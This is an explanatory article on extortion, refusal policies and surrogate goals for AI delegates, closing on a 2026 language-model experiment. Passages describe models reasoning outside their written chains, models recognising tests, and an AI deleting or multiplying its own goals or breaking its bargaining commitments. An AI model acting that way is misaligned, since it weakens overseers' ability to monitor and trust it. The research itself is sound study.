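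Experience with kidnapping supports the worry about payment. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) reviewed more than four decades of research and cases, many of which he had worked on. He found some evidence that ransoms and political concessions encourage further kidnappings and larger demands, at least where the police are ineffective, but he acknowledged that this finding was not firmly supported.

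A target can limit the damage by making payment depend on continued restraint, for example by paying in instalments that stop if the harm occurs. It needs to do this anyway, because a threatener with s above 0.1 still wants to do the harm after being paid in full. This also makes malice harder to fake profitably. An imitator has to seem willing to hurt those who refuse but spare those who pay, so it must behave like a vengeful agent rather than a generally malicious one. Even with instalments, the target has to keep paying as long as new opportunities to do the harm arise, because each is worth 100s − 10 to the agent.

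### Refusing everyone

The alternative is never to pay. If an instrumental threatener is sure that the target will refuse, p is 0 and its threat is worth −10, so the threatener has no reason to make it. Refusal deprives a malicious threatener with s = 0.2 of the 30, but that threatener still gains 10 by doing the harm.

The economists Lapan and Sandler reached a similar conclusion about hostage-taking in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988), which examines when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. As Sandler and Arce summarize the result, the policy works only if terrorists believe the pledge, both sides are fully informed, defences are strong enough to make attacks fail, and the terrorists gain solely from concessions. A fanatical group may take hostages without hope of a deal because even failure advertises its cause or produces martyrs. This motive is not malice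 (a positive s), because the group values the publicity apart from the victim's suffering. An agent that keeps attacking people who never pay may therefore be malicious, or may gain something other than the ransom.

Jenkins describes how hard it is to tell an instrumental threatener from an agent that values harm. In March 1973 members of the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours after hearing this, the group killed two Americans and a Belgian. An instrumental threatener protecting its reputation would have done the same. Jenkins adds that some hostage-takers make demands they know a government will reject, so that they can murder the hostages and blame the government. In such cases, neither conceding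 nor refusing is likely to save the hostages.

The record of refusing to pay kidnappers is mixed. In the 1970s Jenkins and his colleagues at the research organization RAND found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. Jenkins also cites a 2016 study by Brandt, George and Sandler, which argues that kidnappers would have taken more Americans without the American policy of refusal. Another study he cites found that jihadist groups were nearly four times as likely to murder American hostages as other Western ones. He suggests that both the refusal to pay and the groups' intense hostility towards the United States may contribute to this difference. If so, a policy that deters some instrumental kidnappers also leaves the victims of hostile ones less protected.

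### Who can impose a penalty

Jenkins found that catching and punishing kidnappers reduces kidnapping the most. A large enough penalty deters them whatever their motive, but somebody has to be able to impose it. Trager and Zagorcheva call this the "return address problem", since a state can't retaliate against people it can't find. If an agent expects punishment with probability r, the penalty must exceed (100s − 10)/r to deter it. For a threatener with s = 0.5 and a one-in-four chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 160, compared with 40 if punishment were certain.

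Trager and Zagorcheva propose deterring the attackers' backers, and deterring the attackers themselves while they are still preparing. Financiers and state sponsors often care less about the cause than the attackers do, and states are easier to find. Smaller penalties can be enough to deter early preparations, because the attack may still fail and so is worth less to those planning it. This approach helps against a malicious agent that depends on others who don't share its malice, but it does little against one that can act alone and immediately.

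Whoever imposes the penalty has the same credibility problem as a threatener, since punishing usually hurts the punisher too and can't undo the harm. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore require that the punisher be no worse off in the long run for following through. As with any threat, the punisher must also convince the agent that it won't be punished if it holds back.

An AI system targeted by a malicious agent may be too weak to punish it alone, even if a coalition could deter it. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that spite could also make AIs that share human aims less willing to ally against those that don't.

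## Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that a principal gives its delegate but doesn't care about, in the hope that others will threaten this goal instead of anything that matters. It is meant to change what a threatener destroys if it carries out its threat, whereas penalties and payments are meant to stop it from doing so.

Baumann's 2017 post, which gave the idea its name, explains it with a deliberately pointless object. Alice, who faces death threats from Bob, changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter. If U is her old utility function and V represents her aversion to the sphere, her new utility function is U′ = U + V. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere unless she pays. Alice takes this as seriously as a death threat, so Bob is as likely to get his money as before. If she refuses and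 he carries out the threat, the sphere exists and Alice is still alive, which is terrible according to U′ but harmless according to U.

People can't easily change their values to include a surrogate goal. Baumann suggests that a society might be able to instil a somewhat arbitrary goal in its next generation. He also says that outrage over burned flags or holy books might count as a surrogate goal, with the symbol standing in for the success of the country or religion, but he calls this debatable. Surrogate goals suit AI systems better because a developer could build them in from the start.

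Caspar Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He worried about an AI whose values include an exact description of what humans care about, because that description also identifies the outcomes humans would find worse than death. An extortionist could threaten those outcomes, or a single computing error could reverse the sign of the AI's goals and make it pursue them. Yudkowsky imagined adding a term to the AI's values that makes the worst possible event the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. Extortionists would then threaten to produce the paper, and an AI with reversed goals would fill the universe with copies of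 it. He thought the idea would fail, for a reason discussed below. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) were more hopeful. Their *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* awarded Baumann's post $2,000 and called adding failsafes to an AI's utility function promising.

### Redirecting the threat worth 30

Suppose the principal in the running example gives its delegate an aversion to the sphere, which the delegate counts as a loss of 100, exactly as bad as the original harm. Making the sphere costs the threatener 9, compared with 10 for the original harm. The threatener is purely instrumental (s = 0) and has bound itself to execute after a refusal, and the delegate gives in to either threat with probability p. The original threat is worth 40p − 10, as before, and the surrogate threat is worth

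30p − 9(1 − p) = 39p − 9.

This is 1 − p more, because the surrogate threat saves the threatener 1 whenever the delegate refuses. The threatener therefore prefers to threaten the sphere unless the delegate is certain to give in. The table shows the case where p is 1/2.

| | Original threat | Surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's cost of execution | 10 | 9 |
| Loss from execution, as the delegate counts it | 100 | 100 |
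| Loss from execution, to the principal | 100 | 0 |
| Threatener's expected gain | 10 | 10.5 |
| Principal's expected loss through concessions | 15 | 15 |
| Principal's expected loss through execution | 50 | 0 |

The principal's total expected loss falls from 65 to 15. The remaining loss comes from concessions, which a surrogate goal isn't meant to reduce. Baumann also warns that a malicious agent could still use what it extorts to gain more power. The calculation assumes that the threatener gains nothing from the harm itself, since one that enjoys the harm would lose that enjoyment by switching its threat to the sphere.

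The delegate must value the sphere at about 100 because that value determines when it gives in. With a loss of 100 at stake, it concedes a demand of 30 once it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be carried out. If it valued the sphere at 60, it would hold out until the risk reached 50%, so it would refuse more surrogate threats than original ones. If it valued the sphere at 200, it would concede at 15%, and the principal would lose the 30 more often.

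The surrogate goal stops working if the delegate concedes to the surrogate threat even slightly too rarely. When p is 1/2, the original threat is worth 10 to the threatener. If the delegate's chance of conceding to the surrogate threat drops below about 48.7%, that threat is worth less than 10, and the threatener would go back to threatening the principal's real interests.

The discount of 1 also has a drawback. The original threat is worth making only if p is above 25%, but the surrogate threat is worth making from about 23%. A principal whose delegate gives in 24% of the time would not have been threatened before, but now loses about 7 on average through concessions. A smaller discount narrows this range. If the sphere costs 9.9 to make, surrogate threats are worth making from 24.8%. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that an infinitesimal concession would be enough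 if neither side had private information about its costs, but in practice they usually do.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, use a version without a discount, in which the surrogate act costs the threatener exactly as much as the original one. For example, someone who could spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business can threaten to burn the $100 instead. The threatener is then indifferent and might still choose the advertisements. To make it prefer the surrogate threat, they suggest, the principal could also commit the delegate to give in slightly less often to original threats. If both threats cost 10 to execute and the delegate concedes to 50% of surrogate threats but only 49% of original ones, the surrogate threat is worth 10 and the original 9.6. The threatener then prefers the surrogate threat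 and is exactly as well off as it was before. However, a threatener that overlooks the surrogate goal will be refused more often, and the principal will suffer the extra harm.

### What makes a good surrogate goal

A surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the delegate's ordinary work. A delegate that hates platinum spheres, for example, might buy up platinum or spy on refineries at its principal's expense. The exact diameter in Baumann's example helps prevent this, because spheres of precisely that size don't normally occur by chance. Specifying a temperature or a complicated shape as well would make the object even rarer.

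Baumann finds it more elegant to use a dormant goal, which becomes active only when someone makes a threat. A delegate with a dormant goal minds a sphere that someone makes to carry out a threat, but is indifferent to all others. It has no reason to look for spheres, and a prankster who makes one without demanding anything does it no harm. However, the delegate has to recognize threats, which Baumann considers hard to tell apart from mutually beneficial trade. A supplier who says that deliveries will stop unless the price goes up could be an extortionist or could have found a customer who pays more.

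The surrogate goal should also be independent of the original goal, so that no single act violates both. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could violate both goals by killing her, and she would gain nothing from having it.

Even with an independent surrogate goal, a threatener may threaten both the surrogate and the original goal to increase the pressure. Suppose the delegate thinks there is a 20% chance that the threatener will carry out the threat. If only the sphere is at stake, the delegate refuses, because its expected loss is 20 and giving in would lose it 30. If the threatener adds the original harm, the expected loss rises to 40 and the delegate gives in. Baumann points out that making the delegate care more about the sphere doesn't reliably prevent this, since Bob may want to make the biggest threat he can.

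His remedy is a surrogate goal that can scale with the stakes, such as one under which spheres get worse without limit as they get larger. If a sphere twice as bad costs twice as much to make, the threatener can put 200 at stake for 18, which is less than the 19 it would cost to combine the ordinary sphere with the original harm.

### Leaving the threatener no worse off

Baumann classifies changes to an agent's goals by their effect on those who threaten it. A threatener-friendly change makes threats more attractive, a threatener-hostile change makes them less attractive, and a threatener-neutral change has no effect on their attractiveness. He argues that a surrogate goal should be as close to neutral as possible. A friendly change is a problem because it leads to more extortion.

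A target would like threats to be less profitable, but a threatener that stands to lose from a hostile change has a reason to punish targets for making it, to discourage others. Before Alice changes her goals she is indifferent to spheres, so only a punishment aimed at what she already cares about could deter her. Trying to get rid of dangerous threats could therefore provoke one. Baumann doesn't regard this risk as a decisive reason to avoid hostile measures, and he thinks that some, such as committing never to give in, might turn out to be valuable. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal before trying them, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate.

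Oesterheld and colleagues see another advantage in leaving the threatener's prospects unchanged, since the principal then doesn't need to know what they are. If the principal instead paid the threatener to go away, it would have to match what the threatener expected to gain from the threat. In the example, this is 10 if the delegate gives in half the time but only 2 if it gives in 30% of the time. A principal that misjudged how often the delegate gives in would pay too much, or too little to have any effect. With a surrogate goal, the delegate responds as it would have anyway.

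Neutrality is hard to maintain as circumstances change. If new mining technology cut the cost of the sphere from 9 to 2, surrogate threats would become profitable once p exceeded 1/16. If industry used up the world's platinum and the cost rose to 15, the threatener would return to the original threat. Costs also vary between threateners. The surrogate goal gives someone who owns a platinum refinery but can't harm the principal a threat they didn't have before.

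Baumann therefore suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten in step with the original goal. Burning money does this fairly well when the original threat also costs money, because the threatener can burn whatever it would otherwise have spent. The agent could also use a rule to pick a suitable surrogate goal for each situation. It could even declare that it cares about whichever one it would choose if it had worked out all the details. But nobody can threaten a goal they can't identify, so this only works if threateners can work out the details too. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) returns to the difficulty of keeping a surrogate goal neutral while making sure it remains the preferred target.

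A more ambitious version makes the delegate averse to a surrogate act that the principal would welcome, so carrying out the threat benefits the principal. The danger is that the delegate would also work against that outcome when no one is making a threat. A dormant goal might avoid this, but Baumann considers the variant particularly brittle.

### Responding to threats without new values

A delegate can act as if it dreaded spheres without actually dreading them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda uses the term "concession equivalence" for the behaviour that a surrogate goal is supposed to produce. A surrogate threat is a threat to do something that would leave the threatener worse off but wouldn't harm the target's original goal. A target's policy is concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible original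 threat that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threats must be equally credible because a target may reasonably ignore a threat of either kind that it doesn't believe.

A delegate can behave this way because it has a real aversion to the sphere or because it follows a rule for answering threats. Some of the language-model agents that Oesterheld and colleagues built first check whether a threat is a surrogate threat, then work out which ordinary threat it stands for and respond to that one. In the running example, such a delegate would treat "pay 30 or I make the sphere" as "pay 30 or I do 100 of harm". It has no reason to guard platinum refineries, because it doesn't mind spheres.

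A delegate that only follows a rule has a reason to break it. When a surrogate threat arrives, the principal loses 30 if the delegate gives in and nothing if it refuses. A delegate that dreads the sphere wants to give in anyway, but a rule-following delegate would serve its principal better in that instance by refusing. If the threatener expects a refusal, it will make the original threat instead. The rule therefore works only if the threatener has reason to believe that the delegate will follow it.

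If the threatener has some doubt that the delegate will give in to the surrogate threat as often as to the original, a larger discount can compensate. If the sphere costs only 5 to make, the surrogate threat is worth as much as the original at p = 1/2 even if the delegate gives in to it only 43% of the time. But the larger discount also makes surrogate threats profitable once p exceeds 1/7.

For similar reasons, surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. If a principal decides how its delegate will bargain, knowing that an executed threat will only produce a sphere, it has little to lose by making the delegate more demanding. A delegate that already has the surrogate goal and decides for itself how to bargain will be more careful, because it has something to lose.

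### Whether the agent would keep the goal

Yudkowsky objects that an AI with a surrogate goal would want to get rid of that goal. The AI would understand that people would produce the piece of paper only because it dreads it, so the best way to prevent the paper would be to build a successor that doesn't care about it. In his terms, the AI's utility function is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with these goals would choose not to keep them.

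Baumann adds a second way the goal could be unstable. Alice gave herself a surrogate goal to protect her life. Now that she cares about spheres, she has the same reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, and then to protect that one with a third.

In the running example, adding goals is a bigger problem than deleting them. If the delegate deleted its aversion to the sphere, the threatener would go back to the original harm, which the delegate also counts as a loss of 100, so the delegate would gain almost nothing. Adding a second surrogate goal would reduce the delegate's own loss from 100 to 0 if a threat were carried out. Deletion is more tempting if the threatener can make spheres but can't harm the principal in any other way, or if the delegate minds the surrogate far more than anything else, as Yudkowsky's AI does.

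The principal might not mind a chain of surrogate goals, because carrying out a threat against any of them would still not harm it. But the threatener must lose slightly less by threatening each new surrogate than the last. If that loss fell by 10% with each surrogate, it would be about 4.8 for the seventh, and threats would be worthwhile once p passed 14% instead of 25%. A threatener that lost track of the chain might also return to the original threat.

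Yudkowsky's fix is to choose an event that would happen at least once, even without a threat, unless the AI prevented it. The AI then has a reason to keep the surrogate goal, because deleting it would let the event happen. This conflicts with Baumann's advice to choose something that almost never occurs, and Yudkowsky accepts that the AI would have to spend a little effort on preventing the event. For early AI systems, he would rather developers never gave the AI a full description of human values, so that it contains no account of the outcomes people would find worse than death.

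Baumann's first reply is that Alice could commit herself to making no further changes, for example by valuing her new goals for their own sake. He admits he doesn't know how to implement this, and that making changes impossible could be a mistake if she later discovers a good reason for one. In the comments on Baumann's site, a reader objected that an agent forbidden to change its goals would look for the closest permitted alternative. It might change the way it makes decisions to resist extortion, or even end its own existence to remove any reason to make spheres. Another reader suggested a surrogate goal whose violation would be about as hard to bring about as the outcomes the agent originally feared most. The agent would then end its existence only in roughly the cases where doing so would also have served its original goals.

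A reply in the same discussion points out that deleting the goal might provoke punishment, because it would improve the agent's bargaining position at the threatener's expense. This would discourage deletion, but only if threateners notice the deletion and can respond.

Baumann's other reply relies on updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory sticks to the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, even when departing from it would give a better result in a particular case. An updateless Alice never comes to dislike spheres, so she has no new goal to delete or protect. She takes threats to create spheres seriously because, judged by U, that policy is better than one that leads Bob to threaten her life again.

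This answers Yudkowsky's objection for agents of that kind, but it doesn't guarantee that they would choose a surrogate policy. If refusing every threat would stop Bob from making any, an updateless Alice would do better to refuse them all. The surrogate policy appeals to her when she expects some threats whatever she does.

### Several agents with surrogate goals

Surrogate goals may also fail when one harmful act affects several targets. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives also don't want her to die, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them has chosen a different surrogate goal, each surrogate threat puts pressure on only one person, so Bob may still prefer to threaten Alice's life.

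Whether two firms share a surrogate goal can change which threat is cheaper to carry out. Suppose the firms share a warehouse, and burning it down would hurt both and cost the threatener 10. Carrying out a threat against a sphere costs 9. If each firm's surrogate goal concerns its own sphere, threatening both firms this way would cost 18 to carry out, so the fire is cheaper. If both goals concern the same sphere, a single threat costing 9 is enough, and the fire is more expensive.

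Sharing a surrogate goal is risky if the agents' original goals overlap only partly. For example, a third firm with no stake in the warehouse might adopt the same sphere as its surrogate goal. A threat meant to extract money from the first two firms would then also threaten the third, which could lose 30 even though the threat would not have affected it before.

Baumann proposes, as a solution, that all agents use the same rule for matching original goals to surrogate ones. The rule should be an isometry, which means it preserves distances, so that any two agents' surrogate goals are as similar as their original goals. Agents could get different surrogates by using long random numbers, but getting matching ones is harder because the choice is so arbitrary. If they can't communicate, they need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for everyone to expect everyone else to choose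 it.

Even if the agents found such a rule, some might have reasons to break it. An agent with an unusual surrogate goal may face fewer threats and waste less responding to them. But an agent might prefer a popular surrogate goal if those who share it are powerful enough to forbid others from threatening it. Baumann concludes that nobody can predict the outcome without a better understanding of threats among many agents.

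Third parties can complicate the use of surrogate goals even when only one agent has one. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an original threat by one agent against another may involve a third, while a simple surrogate threat may not. If a fire at the warehouse could spread to a neighbour's house, the neighbour might urge the firm to pay, or might help it guard the building. The neighbour would have no stake in a platinum sphere, so the threatener would face a different situation even if the firm took both threats equally seriously.

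The target may also have options besides giving in or refusing. A business facing hostile advertisements could run favourable ones to limit the damage. If the threatener says it will burn $100 instead, favourable advertisements achieve nothing, and it is unclear what the delegate should do instead of running them.

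## Credibility and private information

Even a threatener that does not value harm for its own sake (s = 0) may ignore the surrogate goal and threaten what the principal actually cares about. It may doubt that the delegate objects to the sphere being made, or it may know that making the sphere would cost more than the target thinks.

### Believing that the delegate minds

Baumann points out that a threatener chooses what to threaten based on what it believes about the delegate's goals. If Bob wrongly thinks that Alice dreads platinum spheres, he will threaten to make one, and she can ignore him. If she does dread them but he suspects she is pretending, he will threaten her life instead. Baumann notes that she is then no worse off than if she had never changed her goals, because she still cares about survival and responds to the threat the same way.

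Oesterheld and colleagues require the threatener to trust that the delegate cares about the surrogate act just as much as the original one, not merely that it has some aversion to the sphere. With a sphere that costs 9 and a delegate that gives in to half of all original threats, the threatener prefers the sphere only if it expects to succeed at least 48.7% of the time. If it believes there is a probability b that the delegate treats surrogate threats the same way as original ones, and that otherwise the delegate always refuses them, it expects a concession with probability b/2, so b must be above about 97%.

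Observers usually infer what an agent values from what it does. If a delegate keeps paying for guards and sprinklers at a warehouse, they will conclude that it cares about the warehouse. Baumann showed in his 2018 post that this creates a dilemma, because a surrogate goal is supposed to leave ordinary conduct alone. If a delegate spends nothing on preventing spheres, observers have no reason to think it minds them. Threateners will then believe in its original goal but not its surrogate goal, and will target the original.

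A dormant goal makes this worse. Until somebody makes a surrogate threat, a delegate with such a goal behaves exactly like one that only claims to have it, so a threatener learns nothing by watching. Even the response to a surrogate threat may reveal little. Suppose observers start out 50% sure that the goal is real, pretenders never give in, and delegates with the real goal give in half the time. A single concession would prove the goal is real, but a refusal would only lower the observers' estimate to one in three. Whoever makes the first surrogate threat must also do so while still far less than 97% sure that the goal is real.

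### Spending money on the goal

Baumann suggests that an agent might spend some resources on its surrogate goal to make it believable, although this would waste them. The spending is convincing only if an agent that was pretending to have the goal wouldn't spend as much.

In a single encounter, a principal who fakes a surrogate goal would give up more to be believed than one whose goal is real. A principal facing the original threat expects to lose 65. If the threatener believes in the surrogate goal, the expected loss falls to 15 when the goal is real, because the delegate still makes concessions. It falls to 0 when the goal is fake, because the delegate refuses every surrogate threat and the sphere hurts nobody. Being believed is therefore worth 65 to the pretender and 50 to the honest principal.

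An honest principal has the advantage over many encounters, because a pretender's constant refusals eventually expose it. If the first encounter exposed the pretender, sacrificing 70 on a display would not be worthwhile for it, but would be for an honest principal that expected two or more such threats. The sacrifice still exceeds the principal's average loss from one original threat, so this approach suits only delegates that expect to be threatened often.

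To keep the surrogate goal stable, Yudkowsky proposes an event that would happen unless the AI prevented it. This would also give observers some behavior to watch. But if preventing the event takes few resources, an AI that only pretends to have the goal could do it too.

### Looking inside the delegate

Baumann's preferred solution is to build advanced AI systems whose goals everyone can see, or to let the threatener run a faithful simulation of the delegate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, also think that an altered utility function is credible only if others can see much of how the delegate makes decisions. They think this is sometimes possible, but not when the decisions are made in people's minds.

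Reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to check its goals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says his team at Anthropic, which studies how AI models work internally, worries that models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An inspector would therefore need to examine a model's internal activity directly. Developers can do this with their own models, but a threatener usually can't, and such access may also be impractical to provide. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that commitments requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different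 agents may implement them in incompatible ways.

Simulation can build trust, but not complete trust if it costs something. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, imagine a woman deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000. Honest management would earn $50,000 for the two of them to share, but the company could instruct the AI to steal everything. If she has no way to check, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, the game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone) in which both are better off. She runs the simulation five times out of six and otherwise trusts the company without checking, and the company cheats 7% of the time. If the company never cheated, she would have no reason to keep paying for simulations, and once she stopped, it would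 always cheat.

This model is only a rough guide to threats. It assumes that the AI can't tell it is being simulated, or can't act on that knowledge, but some language models already recognize tests. It also assumes that whoever runs the simulation then does what is best for itself, which rules out executing a threat at a loss. Kovařík and colleagues found that simulation can harm both sides when their cooperation depends on the simulated party's privacy. A delegate has its own reason to want privacy, because an exact simulation would show the threatener both whether the delegate minds spheres and the largest demand it would accept. The threatener would then not need to execute any threat, and might collect much more than 30.

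Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose using promises that others can check afterwards from the parties' actions, so that courts or damage to reputation can enforce them. A promise to take surrogate threats seriously is hard to check because the delegate is meant to give in only some of the time, so one that refuses may have kept its promise. A delegate could tie its answer to a public random draw, which anyone could verify. But it would have to publish the probability of giving in, and threateners would then know what to expect from original threats as well.

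### Building the goal in from the start

An agent that adopts a surrogate goal later in life has a motive to keep quiet about it. Baumann observes that once Alice dreads spheres, telling people about it may lead them to threaten to make one. He recommends announcing the change before making it, or giving an AI system the goal from the beginning.

With the figures used here, the target has as little reason to hide the surrogate goal as to delete it, because the threatener would then go back to threatening the original harm.

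When a developer builds in the surrogate goal, the developer is the one who announces it, and it wants threateners to know. But a false announcement would serve its customers even better than a true one, at least until someone found out. A company that sold the same delegate to thousands of principals would, like Schelling's insurance company, have more to lose from exposure than any one principal. Its announcement might therefore be more credible than a principal's, especially if outside auditors had observed the training.

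### An uncertain target

A threatener may accept that the surrogate goal is real and still be unsure how good a target it makes. In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann models this with a single measure of vulnerability, which combines how much the target cares, how costly the threat is to carry out and how third parties might punish it. Let XO and XS be the threatener's uncertain estimates for the original and surrogate goals, and let u(x) be its utility from threatening a target of vulnerability x. It chooses the surrogate if

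E[u(XS)] > E[u(XO)],

where E stands for the expected value.

If u is a straight line, only the average estimates matter and a marginally more vulnerable surrogate is enough. The surrogate needs a larger advantage if u flattens out, meaning that the threatener has much to lose from picking an invulnerable target and little to gain from an extremely vulnerable one. One of Baumann's examples is u(x) = 1 − 1/x, with estimates that follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed). If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the logarithm, the threatener chooses the surrogate when

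μS − σS²/2 > μO − σO²/2.

Suppose it knows that the original goal's vulnerability is exactly 1. The surrogate's average vulnerability must then be at least 28% higher if σS is 0.5, and about 2.7 times as high if σS is 1.

Uncertainty makes the surrogate more attractive to a threatener drawn by the chance of an unusually vulnerable target, such as one with u(x) = x². The surrogate's average vulnerability could then even be somewhat lower than the original's. A principal that doesn't know which kind of threatener it faces would have to prepare for the cautious one. Baumann suspects that principals can more easily influence how vulnerable the surrogate looks on average than how uncertain threateners are about it. If so, they would have to compensate for the uncertainty by making the surrogate easier to threaten.

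### Costs that only the threatener knows

The target may also misjudge how much carrying out each threat would hurt the threatener, for example because it doesn't know how the threatener's allies would react. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) begins with a game in which the target either gives in and loses R, or refuses and loses T if the threatener carries out the threat. Only the threatener knows θ, its payoff from carrying out the threat, which may be positive, for instance if doing so helps its reputation. The threatener is not bound by any commitment, so it carries out the threat only if θ is at least 0. The target gives in if the probability of that is greater than R/T, which is Ellsberg's critical risk.

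A surrogate goal means that there are two such payoffs, θO for executing the original threat and θS for executing the surrogate one. Baumann assumes here that everyone believes in the surrogate goal. The threatener then threatens the surrogate whenever θS is greater than θO. If threats end in execution with probability q, the surrogate goal saves the principal, on average,

q × T × P(θS > θO).

The last factor is the probability of deflection. A principal can raise it by choosing a surrogate that takes fewer resources to threaten, but this also lets the threatener hold out for more, because it loses less if negotiations fail.

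Baumann estimates how much more with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the settlement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without an agreement. Let C be the threatener's cost of execution and k a number between 0 and 1 for how credible the threat is. Without an agreement, the target gets −kT and the threatener −kC. A payment of R therefore gains the target kT − R and the threatener R + kC, and the product of these is largest when

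R = k(T − C)/2.

With T = 100, C = 10 and k = 2/3, this gives the familiar demand of 30. Reducing the cost of execution by one unit then raises the settlement by k/2, or 1/3.

### How large a discount to offer

Suppose the target knows only that executing the original threat would cost the threatener about 10, and executing the sphere threat about 10 minus some discount. The true costs are independent and normally distributed around these averages, each with a standard deviation of 1, as in Baumann's example. The delegate gives in half the time and pays the Nash settlement when it does. The table shows the principal's expected losses, with totals calculated before rounding.

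| Average discount | Chance of deflection | Loss through execution | Loss through concessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | 0% | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| 0 | 50% | 25.0 | 15.1 | 40.1 |
| 1 | 76% | 12.0 | 15.2 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 92% | 3.9 | 15.3 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.8 | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.1 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| 6 | almost 100% | 0.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The total is lowest at a discount of about 4.2. Beyond that, almost no original threats remain to deflect, and a larger discount mostly increases what must be given up to settle.

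The best discount is this large because the principal loses 100 if the original threat is executed, while each unit of discount adds only a third of a unit to a settlement. The best discount is much smaller if threats are rarely executed. If the delegate gave in 99% of the time, the principal would expect to lose only 1 from executed threats, and the best discount would be about 0.8. A discount of 4 would then add 1.3 to the expected concessions, so the principal would do better with no surrogate goal.

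Baumann concludes that, with private information, a principal can't have both a high chance of deflection and a negligible loss of bargaining power. For some values of harm and credibility, no surrogate goal is worth adopting, though he finds it plausible that avoiding a very bad outcome would justify this loss. He treats his calculation as a guide to the general pattern and calls the choice of no-agreement payoffs debatable. The Nash solution also assumes that the two sides always settle, whereas a surrogate goal is useful only when they don't. The table leaves out threateners that would have made no threat if the sphere had been more expensive. At a discount of 4.2, surrogate threats become profitable once the delegate gives in more than 16% of the time, compared with 25% for original threats.

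The trade-off is much less severe if the two costs rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, a discount of 1 deflects almost 99% of threats instead of 76%. This is a strong argument for burning money as the surrogate when the original threat also costs money.

### Compensating the threatener for its doubts

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* includes the discount that makes up for a threatener's doubts in its definition of concession equivalence. The discount is the cost of executing the original threat divided by the cost of executing the surrogate threat that the delegate treats as its equal. If the original threat costs 10 and the surrogate, a sphere, costs 9, the ratio is 10/9, or about 1.1.

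When nobody doubts that the delegate cares about the sphere, a ratio barely above 1 is enough. A threatener with doubts takes a risk by threatening the sphere, because a delegate that doesn't care will refuse, and the threatener must then either carry out the threat at a loss to itself or break its commitment. A higher ratio compensates the threatener for this risk by reducing what it loses if the threat fails.

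The earlier calculation also gives the compensation needed. If the demand stays at 30 and the delegate gives in to half of all original threats, a surrogate threat that costs c to execute is worth 15b − c(1 − b/2) to the threatener. This value must be at least 10, which is what the original threat is worth.

| Threatener's belief that the delegate cares (b) | Highest workable cost of the sphere | Cost ratio | Concession rate above which a threatener without doubts would threaten the sphere |
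|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 25% |
| 95% | 8.1 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 90% | 6.4 | 1.6 | 17.5% |
| 80% | 3.3 | 3 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 13 | 2.5% |

If b is below two-thirds, no ratio is high enough to make the threatener switch from the original threat. Even if making the sphere cost nothing, the sphere threat would bring in less than 10 on average.

This minimum is higher for delegates that give in more often. It is 22% for a delegate that gives in to 30% of original threats and 96% for one that gives in to 90%. A delegate that usually gives in has the most trouble redirecting threats, because the threatener would be giving up an original threat that almost always works.

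Compensation also goes to threateners who don't need it. A principal that sets the ratio at 3 to persuade threateners who are 80% sure gives the same terms to those who are certain. By the Nash calculation, those who are certain could then hold out for about 32 instead of 30, and they would find it worthwhile to threaten delegates that give in only slightly more than one time in ten. If the principal can reduce the doubt, for instance by letting an auditor examine the delegate, it can offer everyone a smaller discount.

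## Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal protects a principal only if someone can build a delegate that responds to a harmless threat as it would have responded to a harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build one with language models, in what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. The surrogate goal they used was to prevent a threatener from burning its own money. They published the results in April 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

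### One situation, three threats

The experiment uses 101 short scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model works for. In one of them, David owns a restaurant and has turned down an expensive listing in an online directory owned by ScamCo, a company known for fraud. He knows roughly what it would cost ScamCo to spread damaging rumours about him. In the original threat, ScamCo phones to say that it will spend this sum on rumours unless he buys the listing. In the surrogate threat, it threatens to burn the same sum instead. Every scenario also has a pointless threat, in which the threatener would spend the money on something like baking pineapple pizzas.

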